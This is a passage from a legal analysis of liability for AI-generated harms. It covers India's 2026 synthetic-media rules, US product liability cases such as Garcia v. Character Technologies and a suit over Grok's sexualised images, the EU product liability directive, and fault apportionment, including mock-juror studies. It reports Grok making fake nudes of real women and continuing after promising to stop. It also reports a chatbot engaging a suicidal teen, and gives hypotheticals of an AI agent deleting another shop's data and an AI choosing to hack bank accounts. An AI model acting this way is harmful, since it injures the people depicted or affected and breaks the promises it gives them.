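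The amendments regulate *synthetically generated information*, which rule 2(1)(wa) defines as audio, visual or audio-visual information artificially or algorithmically created or altered with a computer so that it appears real. It must also portray a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find "indistinguishable" from a natural person or a real-world event. The definition excludes routine editing, translation and good-faith preparation of documents, as long as these don't distort the material. MeitY's FAQ on the amendments, *IT Act & Rules*, gives cropping and brightness correction as examples of routine edits.

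This definition fits the requested image well if the picture is realistic, but it would not cover a cartoon of the same woman. It also excludes text, so the new duties do not apply to a written advertisement that promises a false return, a chatbot's written accusation, or written advice on how to commit a crime. Any of these could be covered if the system produced it as a realistic video or in a cloned voice. An earlier draft, from October 2025, referred to "information" generally and might have included text. The older parts of the IT Rules still apply to unlawful text that an intermediary hosts.

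An intermediary has new duties under rule 3(3) if it offers a tool that lets users make or share synthetic information. It must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop them from making unlawful material. According to LawWeb's *India Just Drew a Red Line on Deepfakes* (2026), which goes through the gazette text, the forbidden categories include:

- child sexual abuse material, intimate pictures made without consent, and other obscene or privacy-invading material;
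- false documents and electronic records;
- material relating to explosives, arms or ammunition;
- depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive.

Only the last category depends on deception. Someone who sees a bikini picture posted as Grok's reply to the original photograph may well know it is fake, but the woman pictured can still rely on the categories for intimate or privacy-invading pictures.

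Synthetic material outside the forbidden categories must carry a prominent label, a unique identifier and, as far as technically feasible, permanent metadata. The identifier shows which intermediary's system made the material, not which user requested it. In this respect, MeitY has treated the generator as the source of the content. MeitY adds that a service may not offer options such as removing the watermark or exporting a file without its metadata.

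The final rules set no minimum size for the label. A label on a picture must be prominent and easy to notice, and a recording must begin with a prominent spoken disclosure. The October draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture or run through the first 10% of a recording, and some accounts still give that figure.

The company also has to warn users of the consequences they could face, including legal penalties, suspension and disclosure of their identity to the victim (Kumar, 2026, *The Regulation of Synthetic Media in India*). It must preserve evidence when it closes an account and identify the user to the complainant where the law requires it (Vikaspedia, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*). Disclosing the user's identity could help a woman who wants to sue the man behind a fake nude but doesn't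 know who he is. The rules thus leave the user responsible for his request but also require the company to try to block it.

Rule 4(1A) places further duties on social media services with more than five million registered users in India. Before publishing anything, they must ask the user to declare whether it is synthetic, check the declaration by technical means, and label the material if it is synthetic. The declaration is useful when someone uploads a picture made elsewhere, but it does little when the platform's own chatbot makes and posts the picture, since the company already knows it is synthetic.

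### Removal, and the loss of safe harbour

News reports often describe a general duty to remove unlawful content within three hours. That deadline applies only after a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. Other deadlines run from complaints, as MeitY sets out:

| What starts the clock | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or an authorised official's reasoned notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
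| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or a morphed picture | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A complaint asking for the removal of certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself can therefore trigger the shortest deadline without going to court. This fits awkwardly with *Shreya Singhal*, in which the Supreme Court wanted to spare companies from judging complaints themselves. The government can answer that the deadline is part of due diligence, a condition of Section 79 that is separate from actual knowledge. A fake nude is also much easier to recognise than a false political accusation.

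These deadlines help only when the company has something to remove, such as a picture that Grok posted on X. They do nothing about a picture that a user has already downloaded from a private app, so the duty to prevent harmful content matters much more for a service that only generates content.

A company that neglects its duties under the IT Rules loses the protection of Section 79 and can be prosecuted under existing laws. Under the amendments, a larger social media service also fails in due diligence if, in LawWeb's paraphrase, it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic material that breaks the rules. The word "knowingly" should protect a company whose detector missed a fake. It is less clear whether it protects a company that knew its safeguards were weak but didn't know about a particular picture. The ministry's letters put X in roughly that position.

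Much will depend on what counts as a reasonable technical measure. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* lists this as an open question, and Kumar expects litigation over it. He notes that the verification duties avoid strict liability by requiring only reasonable and proportionate measures. Evidence like the Reuters comparison of Grok with its rivals could help a court decide what is reasonable.

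The ministry also settled platforms' worry that removing posts might count as selecting information, in which case they could lose their exemption by complying with the rules. The amendments state that removing or blocking material in accordance with the rules doesn't breach the conditions in Section 79(2)(a) or (b). They contain no similar assurance about generating material, so a company arguing that its image generator does not "select or modify" can still rely only on the words of the Act.

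### Duties for a company that may not be an intermediary

The ministry has put duties on companies that make content by adding them to rules for companies that carry it. Kumar describes the change as a move from regulating what people post to regulating how they create it. But the duties still apply only to intermediaries, and generating a picture is the activity that makes a company look least like one. A court could resolve this in three ways:

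| How a court classifies the company | Must it follow rule 3(3)? | Does Section 79 protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An originator and not an intermediary | No | No |
| An intermediary that selects or modifies the content | Yes | No |
| An intermediary that meets every condition | Yes | Yes, while it complies |

Kapur's provisional view, which corresponds to the top row, was that OpenAI had no obligation under rule 3(1)(n) because it was not an intermediary. The same reasoning would exempt a standalone image generator from rule 3(3). The company whose generator made a fake would then have no duty under these rules to label it, but the social network where a user posted it would. The victim could still sue the company under ordinary law, and the company could not use Section 79 as a defence.

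The ministry seems to assume that the bottom row applies, since its main threat is the loss of safe harbour. That position requires a court to accept that a model that produces a picture has not selected or modified it, which is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. The ministry makes its rules under the Act, so it can't solve this problem by using them to change a definition that Parliament enacted.

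The middle row seems to fit the Act best. A company that makes a picture at a user's request arguably provides a service with respect to that record on the user's behalf, which is all that Section 2(1)(w) requires. The conditions in Section 79(2) apply only once a company counts as an intermediary, and this company fails one of them. An intermediary's duties would bind it, but threatening to remove its exemption would have no effect, because it never had one for that picture. The practical pressure would come from lawsuits and prosecutions over the picture itself. This reading depends on the phrase "on behalf of another person", which fits a requested image better than an accusation that the model invented.

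Whether Indian law treats an AI company as an intermediary matters most for a company that offers only an AI generator. It matters less for Grok on X, because X hosts the posts and is an intermediary for most of what its users write.

The ministry knew about the difficulty before it wrote the rules. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November, are advisory. Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a summary by an Indian law firm, reports that the committee behind them recommended amending the IT Act to settle how to classify digital businesses that use AI, how to apportion liability, and whether to extend safe harbour to AI systems. The firm questions whether the current definition of an intermediary covers such systems. Three months after the guidelines were published, the ministry changed the rules but not the definition.

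The position has hardly moved since. *Tightening the Safe Harbour* (Sundaram, 2026) discusses a second set of amendments to the IT Rules in April, but when the government described the duties on AI content to Parliament in the middle of the year, it referred to the February amendments. The MP Manish Tewari had asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, and whether the government would write separate rules for services that host other people's data and services that create original material. According to Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function*, the junior minister, Jitin Prasada, replied in writing that both intermediary status and the exemption depend on the nature of the service and the functions it performs. That is a fair reading of a definition that applies record by record, but it doesn't tell a company which functions count. Prasada promised no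 separate rules. He said the government was still consulting and any new law would go through the usual legislative process.

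## How does product liability treat misuse by the user?

Whether Section 230 or India's Section 79 protects a company depends on its relation to the content. Product liability instead depends on whether what the company supplied was defective and whether the defect hurt somebody, so a court doesn't have to work out who wrote which words. In most American states this liability is strict, so a maker can't defend itself by proving that it was careful. The user's conduct still matters, and courts have spent decades deciding which misuse a maker has to plan for. They developed those rules for machines and medicines, though, and an AI company can object that a chatbot's answer is neither.

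### The meat grinder

In 1993 a meat grinder in a New York grocery store caught the hand of Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old employee, and he lost part of his arm. The manufacturer, Hobart, had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard over the opening, but someone had since removed it. The machine had no warning against using it without the guard.

A product has a *design defect* if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous, even when the factory built it exactly as planned. Courts mainly use two tests. Under the *reasonable alternative design* test, the plaintiff must show that a different design would have reduced a foreseeable danger at an acceptable cost. For the grinder, that might be a motor that won't run without the guard. Under the *consumer expectations* test, she must show that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Florida courts mainly use the consumer expectations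 test. New York courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, and plaintiffs usually need evidence of a safer design.

*Failure to warn* is a separate defect. A well-designed grinder may still need a label about a danger that its users wouldn't recognise.

Both kinds of claim cover *foreseeable misuse*, meaning improper use that a maker should expect and design or warn against. But New York's highest court limited this principle in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), in which an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics machine. It held that a maker isn't liable for its design when someone else deliberately disables a key safety feature, even if the maker could have foreseen it. Liriano's design claim failed for this reason, but his warning claim succeeded because the same court held in 1998 that a company may still have to warn people about the danger of removing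 a guard.

Someone who jailbreaks an image generator is rather like the employer who cut the hole, but a user who simply asks for a fake nude and gets it has not disabled any safeguard. In negligence, the foreseeability of jailbreaks counts against the company, but under *Robinson* it wouldn't be enough to save a design claim. New York can, however, hold a maker liable for a guard that is too weak. In *Hoover v. New Holland* (2014), the owner of a post-hole digger had taken off a plastic shield after it broke, and the machine later maimed a teenage girl. The court let a verdict against the maker stand because the jury could find that the shield was too weak for the way people used it. A safeguard that fails when a user rewords a request resembles that shield.

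### Is a chatbot a product?

The Restatement (Third) defines a product as "tangible personal property" distributed commercially, and includes other things, such as electricity, when people buy and use them in a similar way. A language model isn't tangible, and American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopaedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product. A chatbot resembles both the book and the charts in some ways.

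The best-known ruling on the question is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, mostly ones imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In her *Order* (2025), dated 21 May, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the case.

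The company argued that its app was a service. Conway noted that courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products. Instead of classifying the whole app, Conway separated Garcia's allegations about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from those about design. Garcia alleged that the app didn't check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and didn't let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

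Conway allowed the design claims even though the harm came from the conversations, because those conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning is loose, since every output of a chatbot is possible only because of some design choice. Hilbert reads the decision as treating an entire chatbot as a product, which goes further than Conway did. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that the claims targeted the chatbot's architecture and operation, but Conway found complaints about both the design and the conversations.

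Conway also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had contributed its own AI technology to the app and helped to integrate it. That is relevant to any developer whose model other companies deploy. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that such rulings would make developers strictly liable for whatever others build on their models, and so discourage them from sharing those models. The risk is real, but the order is narrower. A component maker is liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the company took a substantial part in integrating it into a product that became defective as a result.

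The company argued that its users had a free speech right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway let it rely on its users' rights but declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech so early in the case. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves its decisions to a language model.

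No court resolved these questions, because the parties agreed to settle the case in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed "in principle" to settle several similar suits. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* quotes one of Garcia's lawyers as saying that the ruling "sets a new precedent". The ruling may persuade other judges, but no appeals court reviewed it.

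### The case against treating output as a product

Critics of the ruling object that a chatbot is a service and that its output is expression. Goldman thinks product liability covers only physical goods, so internet services never qualify. Goldman also says that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only open question is who is speaking. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE criticizes Conway for giving the First Amendment only "a cursory analysis". According to AEI, a Washington think tank, a great deal of precedent supports the company's claim that courts use the First Amendment to dismiss negligence and product claims over harmful speech, as in the suit over Ozzy Osbourne's records.

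The service objection seems the weaker of the two. Courts made manufacturers strictly liable partly because a company that sells the same thing to many people is well placed to find its defects and spread the cost of injuries. That reason applies much better to an app with millions of users than to a barber or an accountant.

The expression objection is harder to answer, though a later Supreme Court ruling weakened one part of it. Goldman argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. A month after Conway's order, the Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. He also argues more broadly that the line between an app's defects and its ideas is "illusory", since nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does.

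### Why plaintiffs plead design

The leading precedent for suing over a product's design is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that showed how fast a user was moving. In 2017 three young men died when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Parents of two of them alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't protect Snap, because the parents were suing over the filter rather than anyone's message, and Snap could have removed the filter without reading or changing any posts.

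A design claim can therefore get a plaintiff past Section 230, avoid the rule that ideas aren't products, and make a free-speech defence harder. Judges have responded by examining one feature at a time. In *ECF 430 Order granting and denying in part*, a 2023 ruling on hundreds of claims about social media addiction, a federal judge in California rejected an "all or nothing" approach and analysed each alleged defect separately.

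The first of the addiction cases to reach a verdict was tried in a state court in Los Angeles. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman known as K.G.M. and awarded her $3 million in compensation (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). According to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026), the jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

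The jury's findings against YouTube concerned negligence, not strict liability. On the Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles' *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors answered yes when asked whether the company was "negligent in the design or operation" of its service. They also found that YouTube should have known its service was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and that it failed to warn users.

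Meta replied that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The appeal may show whether courts can separate the design of a feed from the posts in it.

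Section 230 is less of an obstacle for people who sue chatbot companies, because the model usually generates the harmful words itself. They allege design defects mainly to get around the First Amendment and the rule that product liability does not cover ideas.

### "The model should have refused"

Many complaints about AI are that the model should have refused, and it isn't obvious whether such a complaint is about design or content. A missing age check is clearly a design fault, because one can describe it without mentioning any output and fix it without changing what the app tells adults. A complaint that ChatGPT should not have written a particular sentence is clearly about content. A refusal has features of both. Engineers train and test it like any other safety mechanism. But a meat grinder's guard keeps out every finger, while a refusal has to sort requests by what they mean, so nobody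 can call it defective without first deciding which outputs it should prevent.

Under the reasoning in *Lemmon*, then, "should have refused" isn't purely a design claim, because a refusal replaces one answer with another, whereas Snap could remove the filter without changing any posts. A plaintiff can bring her claim closer to design by relying on how the system behaves across many prompts. For example, Grok complied with 45 of the 55 requests in the first Reuters test, which is evidence about its safeguards that a single picture can't provide.

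Labeling a claim as about content or design matters more for some outputs than others. If the law could punish a person for publishing the same thing, such as a libel, a company gains little by proving that the claim is about content. Fake nudes are probably in this group, though xAI is contesting that in Minnesota. If the words would be lawful in a novel, such as a brooding love story, the label may decide the case, and a jury that calls the story a design defect may be punishing speech. The hardest cases involve a chatbot that encourages a suicidal child. Hilbert writes that in these cases "the speech is the harm" and that courts have no clear basis for separating the speech from the product.

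### Ashley St. Clair's suit

On 15 January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in a New York state court over sexualised pictures that Grok had made of her. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* summarises the complaint, in which St. Clair says that Grok promised to stop when she objected and then produced many more. She argues that Grok is a defective product and that xAI is strictly liable for it. The company moved the case to federal court and sued her in Texas, alleging that she had broken X's user agreement by suing in New York.

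Under New York law, as Baldocchi explains, the plaintiff must show that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in causing her injury. The jury weighs the product's usefulness against its danger. Grok's alleged promise helps her because it suggests a fairly cheap alternative design, which is to block edits of anyone who has objected. The rivals' refusals in the Reuters tests are also evidence that a safer design was possible. X's later restrictions are less useful because American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove a defect. Plaintiffs may, however, use the repair to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

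The balance between a product's usefulness and its danger depends on how people use it. In an invented example, users send an image editor a million requests a day, and 1% of them ask it to undress a real person. A filter would stop 95% of those requests and wrongly refuse 0.5% of the others. It would prevent 9,500 fake nudes a day and block 4,950 harmless edits, a trade-off most jurors would probably accept. If only one request in 10,000 were abusive, the same filter would prevent 95 fakes and block about 5,000 harmless edits, and leaving it out would be easier to defend. Grok in early January, when well over half of the sampled pictures were sexualised, was much closer to the first situation.

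St. Clair didn't request the pictures, but that shouldn't prevent her claim, because courts have extended strict liability to bystanders whom a product foreseeably injures. A bigger obstacle is that strict liability developed around physical injury and property damage, while her main harms are humiliation and distress. Texas law may also apply, since hers appears to be the New York suit that is moving to Texas. A Texas statute requires plaintiffs to prove that a safer alternative design existed, so the comparison with other systems would become essential.

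Baldocchi ends by suggesting that deepfake technology itself may be defective. This suggestion is too broad for a design defect claim, in which the jury compares a product with a safer version of it.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles part of what American judges are still arguing about. Article 4 defines products to include software, and the preamble names AI systems and covers software that people use over a network, so a company can't avoid product liability by calling its chatbot a service. But the preamble also says that information is not a product, so companies may still be able to make a version of the American argument about ideas.

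The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive covers earlier ones. People shown in the images Grok generated in January 2026 therefore can't use the new rules. Courts will have to decide whether a new model inside an existing service counts as a new product.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. If the maker keeps control of the product after release, as with a hosted model, courts judge its safety as of when it leaves that control. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the rivals' refusals would be evidence against Grok but wouldn't be enough on their own to prove it defective.

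The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions make this easier:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| She has a plausible claim, and the company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | The defect |
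| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut each presumption. The first may matter most for AI, because the company usually has the logs of what its filters did.

Under Article 13, a third party's act doesn't reduce the company's liability to the victim if a defect also helped cause the damage. If the victim's own fault contributed, the court may reduce or remove that liability. A company therefore can't shift part of a victim's loss to another user by blaming them for writing the prompt. It can still argue that there was no defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a system to withstand every attack. Article 15 prevents the company from limiting this liability by contract,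 including through its terms of service.

It is less certain whether a request for a fake nude counts as foreseeable use. The preamble extends foreseeable use to misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and a company could argue that this excludes deliberate abuse. But under the preamble, a maker's liability isn't reduced when, for example, a third party exploits a weakness in the product's cybersecurity. If a maker has to guard against hackers, it is hard to see why it could ignore people who type one abusive sentence.

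The directive's main limit is the kind of damage it covers. Article 6 lists death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health", damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation, lost savings, or humiliation that causes no medical condition. A fraud victim who believed an embellished advertisement therefore gets no compensation under it. Member states can't add to the list under the directive, but victims can still bring other claims under national law.

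Member states had until 9 December to put the directive into national law. Germany's new law takes effect that day and covers apps and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria is late, because consultation on a draft ended in November and, as of 4 December, the government had not yet sent parliament a bill (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A victim can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so Austrian judges will have to interpret the old statute in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

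In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made ordinary fault-based claims easier to prove. Those claims can cover some of the harms that the directive leaves out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing back rules of this kind.

### The requested image and the invented accusation

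If a woman's colleague asks an image generator for a fake nude of her and gets it on the first attempt, she can argue in the United States that the missing safeguard is a design defect. The company can't rely on *Robinson*, because the colleague didn't bypass any safeguard. A failure-to-warn claim would add little, because the colleague already knew the picture would hurt her, and she couldn't have used a warning herself since she wasn't using the product. She would still have to persuade the court that the generator is a product and that strict liability covers distress.

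In the EU the generator is a product, and the colleague's request doesn't reduce the company's liability. But the woman in the picture has a claim only if it caused a diagnosed illness, such as depression. She can then recover the cost of treatment and lost earnings, and compensation for suffering where national law allows it. If the picture made her miserable without making her ill, she has to use another law, such as privacy law.

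Product liability does less for a man whom a chatbot falsely calls a convicted thief, even though his case looks much more like a malfunction, because a user asked a neutral question and the system made up a crime. An American judge who followed Conway would probably treat the accusation as an idea within the app. Strict liability would also let him avoid proving the fault that defamation law requires, and the Supreme Court has rejected a similar attempt to avoid such a requirement. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), it held that a public figure could not win damages for emotional distress over a parody without proving actual malice.

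In Europe his claim fails first because product liability doesn't cover loss of reputation. Even if the accusation made him ill, the company could cite *Krone-Verlag* (2021), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a column didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. He could argue that a newspaper only prints its columnist's mistake, while the chatbot's own software produced the false statement. The court decided *Krone-Verlag* under the old directive, and nobody has yet tested that argument under the new one.

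## How is fault divided when both the user and the company contributed?

A victim can often win against both the user and the company, because one party's liability doesn't rule out the other's. In the United States, a jury then assigns each of them a percentage of the fault. No formula produces these percentages, as the Shapley example showed. Legal rules then determine how much each party must pay, and these rules can matter more than the percentages, especially when the user has no money.

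### From percentages to dollars

Suppose a caretaker asks a chatbot how to wire a heater in a neighbour's workshop. The chatbot's instructions are dangerous, the caretaker skips an obvious safety check, and the workshop burns down. The neighbour, who had ignored a broken smoke alarm, loses $100,000. The jury puts 10% of the fault on the neighbour, 60% on the caretaker and 30% on the chatbot company. The caretaker has no savings or insurance.

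Under *comparative negligence*, the court deducts the neighbour's 10% share of the fault, so he can claim $90,000. Under the older rule of *contributory negligence*, which survives in Maryland, Virginia and a few other places, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing. Most states use a compromise, deducting the victim's share but barring the claim once that share reaches a threshold. A victim who bears exactly half of the fault gets nothing under a 50% bar but can still claim half of his loss under a 51% bar.

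Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim may collect everything he is owed from either defendant. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault, usually at least 51%. Others start from several liability but redistribute an uncollectible share among the remaining parties, usually in proportion to their fault (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). In the example, if the user's $60,000 could not be collected, the neighbour, with 10% of the fault, would absorb a quarter of it, and the company, with 30%, would absorb three quarters.

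| Rule between the defendants | What the neighbour collects, all of it from the company |
|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability above a 51% threshold | $30,000 |
| Several liability, with the unpaid share redistributed | $75,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 |

These figures assume comparative negligence, with or without a threshold. Under contributory negligence, the neighbour would collect nothing in any row. A company that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the user, but this user can't pay. The neighbour therefore bears the user's unpaid share under several liability, and the company bears it under joint liability.

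Because of the thresholds, a small difference in fault can also greatly change what the company owes. If the jury had put 50% of the fault on the company and 40% on the user, the company would owe $50,000 under the 51% rule. At 51% and 39%, it would owe $90,000.

The users in the examples so far were careless, but a man who asks a model for a fake nude of a colleague acts on purpose, and a jury might give him 95% of the fault. Under several liability, the company would then pay $5,000 of a $100,000 loss. In some states, the jury can assign the 95% to the user even if he never appears in court. The pen argument would therefore greatly reduce the company's liability, though it fails as a reason to eliminate it.

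Some courts don't let a negligent defendant reduce its damages by assigning a share to an intentional wrongdoer. Under Section 14 of the Restatement (Third) volume on apportionment, a defendant that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about an attack in a shop's car park. Florida's legislature changed the rule in 2023, but only for claims against the owners and operators of property. If the Florida State University suits reach a jury, the families could cite the 1997 case to stop OpenAI from assigning most of the damages to the gunman.

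In California, where the Grok class action is pending, the answer also depends on the kind of loss. Since 1986, a careless defendant in a personal injury case there can be made to pay all of the victim's economic losses, but only its own share of the damages for pain and distress. Suppose a woman has $10,000 in therapy bills and $90,000 in distress, and the company bears 20% of the fault. If the user can't pay, she collects the $10,000 plus 20% of the $90,000, or $28,000, from the company. This rule hurts victims of fake nudes because most of their loss is distress.

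### Who caused the bank hack?

Judges tell jurors what the law is, but jurors bring their own ideas about causes. Carro and Lagnado (2026, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*) studied those ideas in five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In all five, participants read a story in which someone hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation between an AI system and a man named Henry Brown. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

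The researchers changed who chose what. In one version, Brown told the AI to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts. In another he only asked it to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose the hack. The average ratings for causing the losses were as follows:

| Version of the story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 82 | 62 | |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses the hack | 51 | 80 | |
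| The AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | |
| The AI orders the hack, and Brown carries it out | 84 | 56 | |
| The AI asks for money, and Brown chooses the hack | 93 | 27 | |
| Brown orders the hack, and the developer knew of the danger | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| The AI chooses the hack, and the developer skipped safety tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |

The first two rows suggest that the line between user-instructed and model-originated content matches the ordinary intuition that whoever chose the harmful act did most to cause the harm. When Brown ordered the hack, participants thought the losses were about equally unlikely without him and without the AI, but they gave him 87 for blame and the AI 47, so they were not judging only by what would have happened otherwise. Hart and Honoré's principle about free and deliberate acts explains this quite well, except that participants extended it to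 a machine.

The role-swap study, in the fourth and fifth rows, fits the line less well, because people seem to judge who made a contribution as well as what it was. A person who thought of the hack himself got a rating of 93, while an AI that did so got 80. A vague request for money got Brown a rating of 51 and the AI only 27. When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, participants rated the human as the greater cause in either role.

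Adding a careless developer did little to lower a malicious user's rating. Brown's rating stayed in the eighties when he ordered the hack, and the developer, who had found the danger in testing and released the system anyway, was rated almost as high. Participants also thought the developer better able than Brown to foresee the losses, by 81 to 71. They plainly didn't share the pen argument's assumption that only one party can be responsible. When the AI chose the hack, the developer's presence reduced Brown's rating from 51 to 38 but left the AI's much the same. Brown's rating fell even though he had left the system unattended in this version while he went shopping, which might have been expected to raise it.

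The last study split the AI into a language model, which planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When Brown only asked for money, the tool scored 78, the model 69 and Brown 25. Brown had scored 51 for the same conduct in the second row of the table. A lawyer could exploit this, because describing the same software as two components seems to make the user look less important. The Shapley split had the same weakness.

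These ratings are not shares of fault, because each party had its own scale, the ratings don't add up to 100, and nobody had to decide who would pay. Carro and Lagnado also used a single kind of crime, and they note that their results may not extend beyond it. Participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", which would be disputed in a real case. Few transcripts are as clear as either version of the story. If a user asks for something "a bit more daring" and gets a nude, the experiments don't tell us which row his case belongs in.

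### When jurors can't blame the machine

Jurors have to divide a fixed 100% among people and companies, with nothing for the AI. Nguyen's team tested what happens to the blame that people would otherwise have put on it. They recruited 199 American graduates as mock jurors and taught them to look for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each juror judged two of four stories, all about accidental losses of $100,000:

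- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer pleading for rescue, one of them with AI, and a scammer uses one to extract a ransom from her husband.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet that a friend gave him, adds the friend's own advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads an unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website, and it deletes the data of a shop that shares his server.

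In the first phase, the jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. The third phase added the payment rules.

In the first phase, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story, and the AI received some fault in 97 individual verdicts (25%). Jurors faulted it more often in the stories about the novel and the server, where the researchers had made the company a cause of the loss.

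In the story about the novel, three jurors each initially assigned 10% of the blame to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. The table shows how they divided the blame in their second verdicts and what the author would collect if the editor couldn't pay.

| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Author | Company | Editor | Author collects, several liability | Author collects, joint and several liability |
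|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Raised the author and the editor and lowered the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The researchers call it "blame leakage" when blame moves from the AI to the victim or the user. If the company should absorb the AI's whole share, both the second and third jurors leaked blame, as did 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. If everyone's share should be scaled up instead, only the third juror did, and the figure is 27%. The two figures are far apart because many jurors did roughly what the second one did. By the stricter measure, the blame went to the victim alone in 10 verdicts, to the user alone in 13 and to both in 3.

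Which end of the range is better depends on what the AI's share represented. An employer is liable for an employee's whole share of fault, and a company is arguably in the same position with its own AI, which favours 73%. When a party can't pay, American courts more often scale up the remaining shares, which favours 27%. But that practice deals with a separate wrongdoer, and the AI was never separate from the company that ran it. Still, some jurors may have blamed the AI for something the user had told it to do, so 27% is the safer estimate of how often jurors treated the company more leniently than their own first verdict implied.

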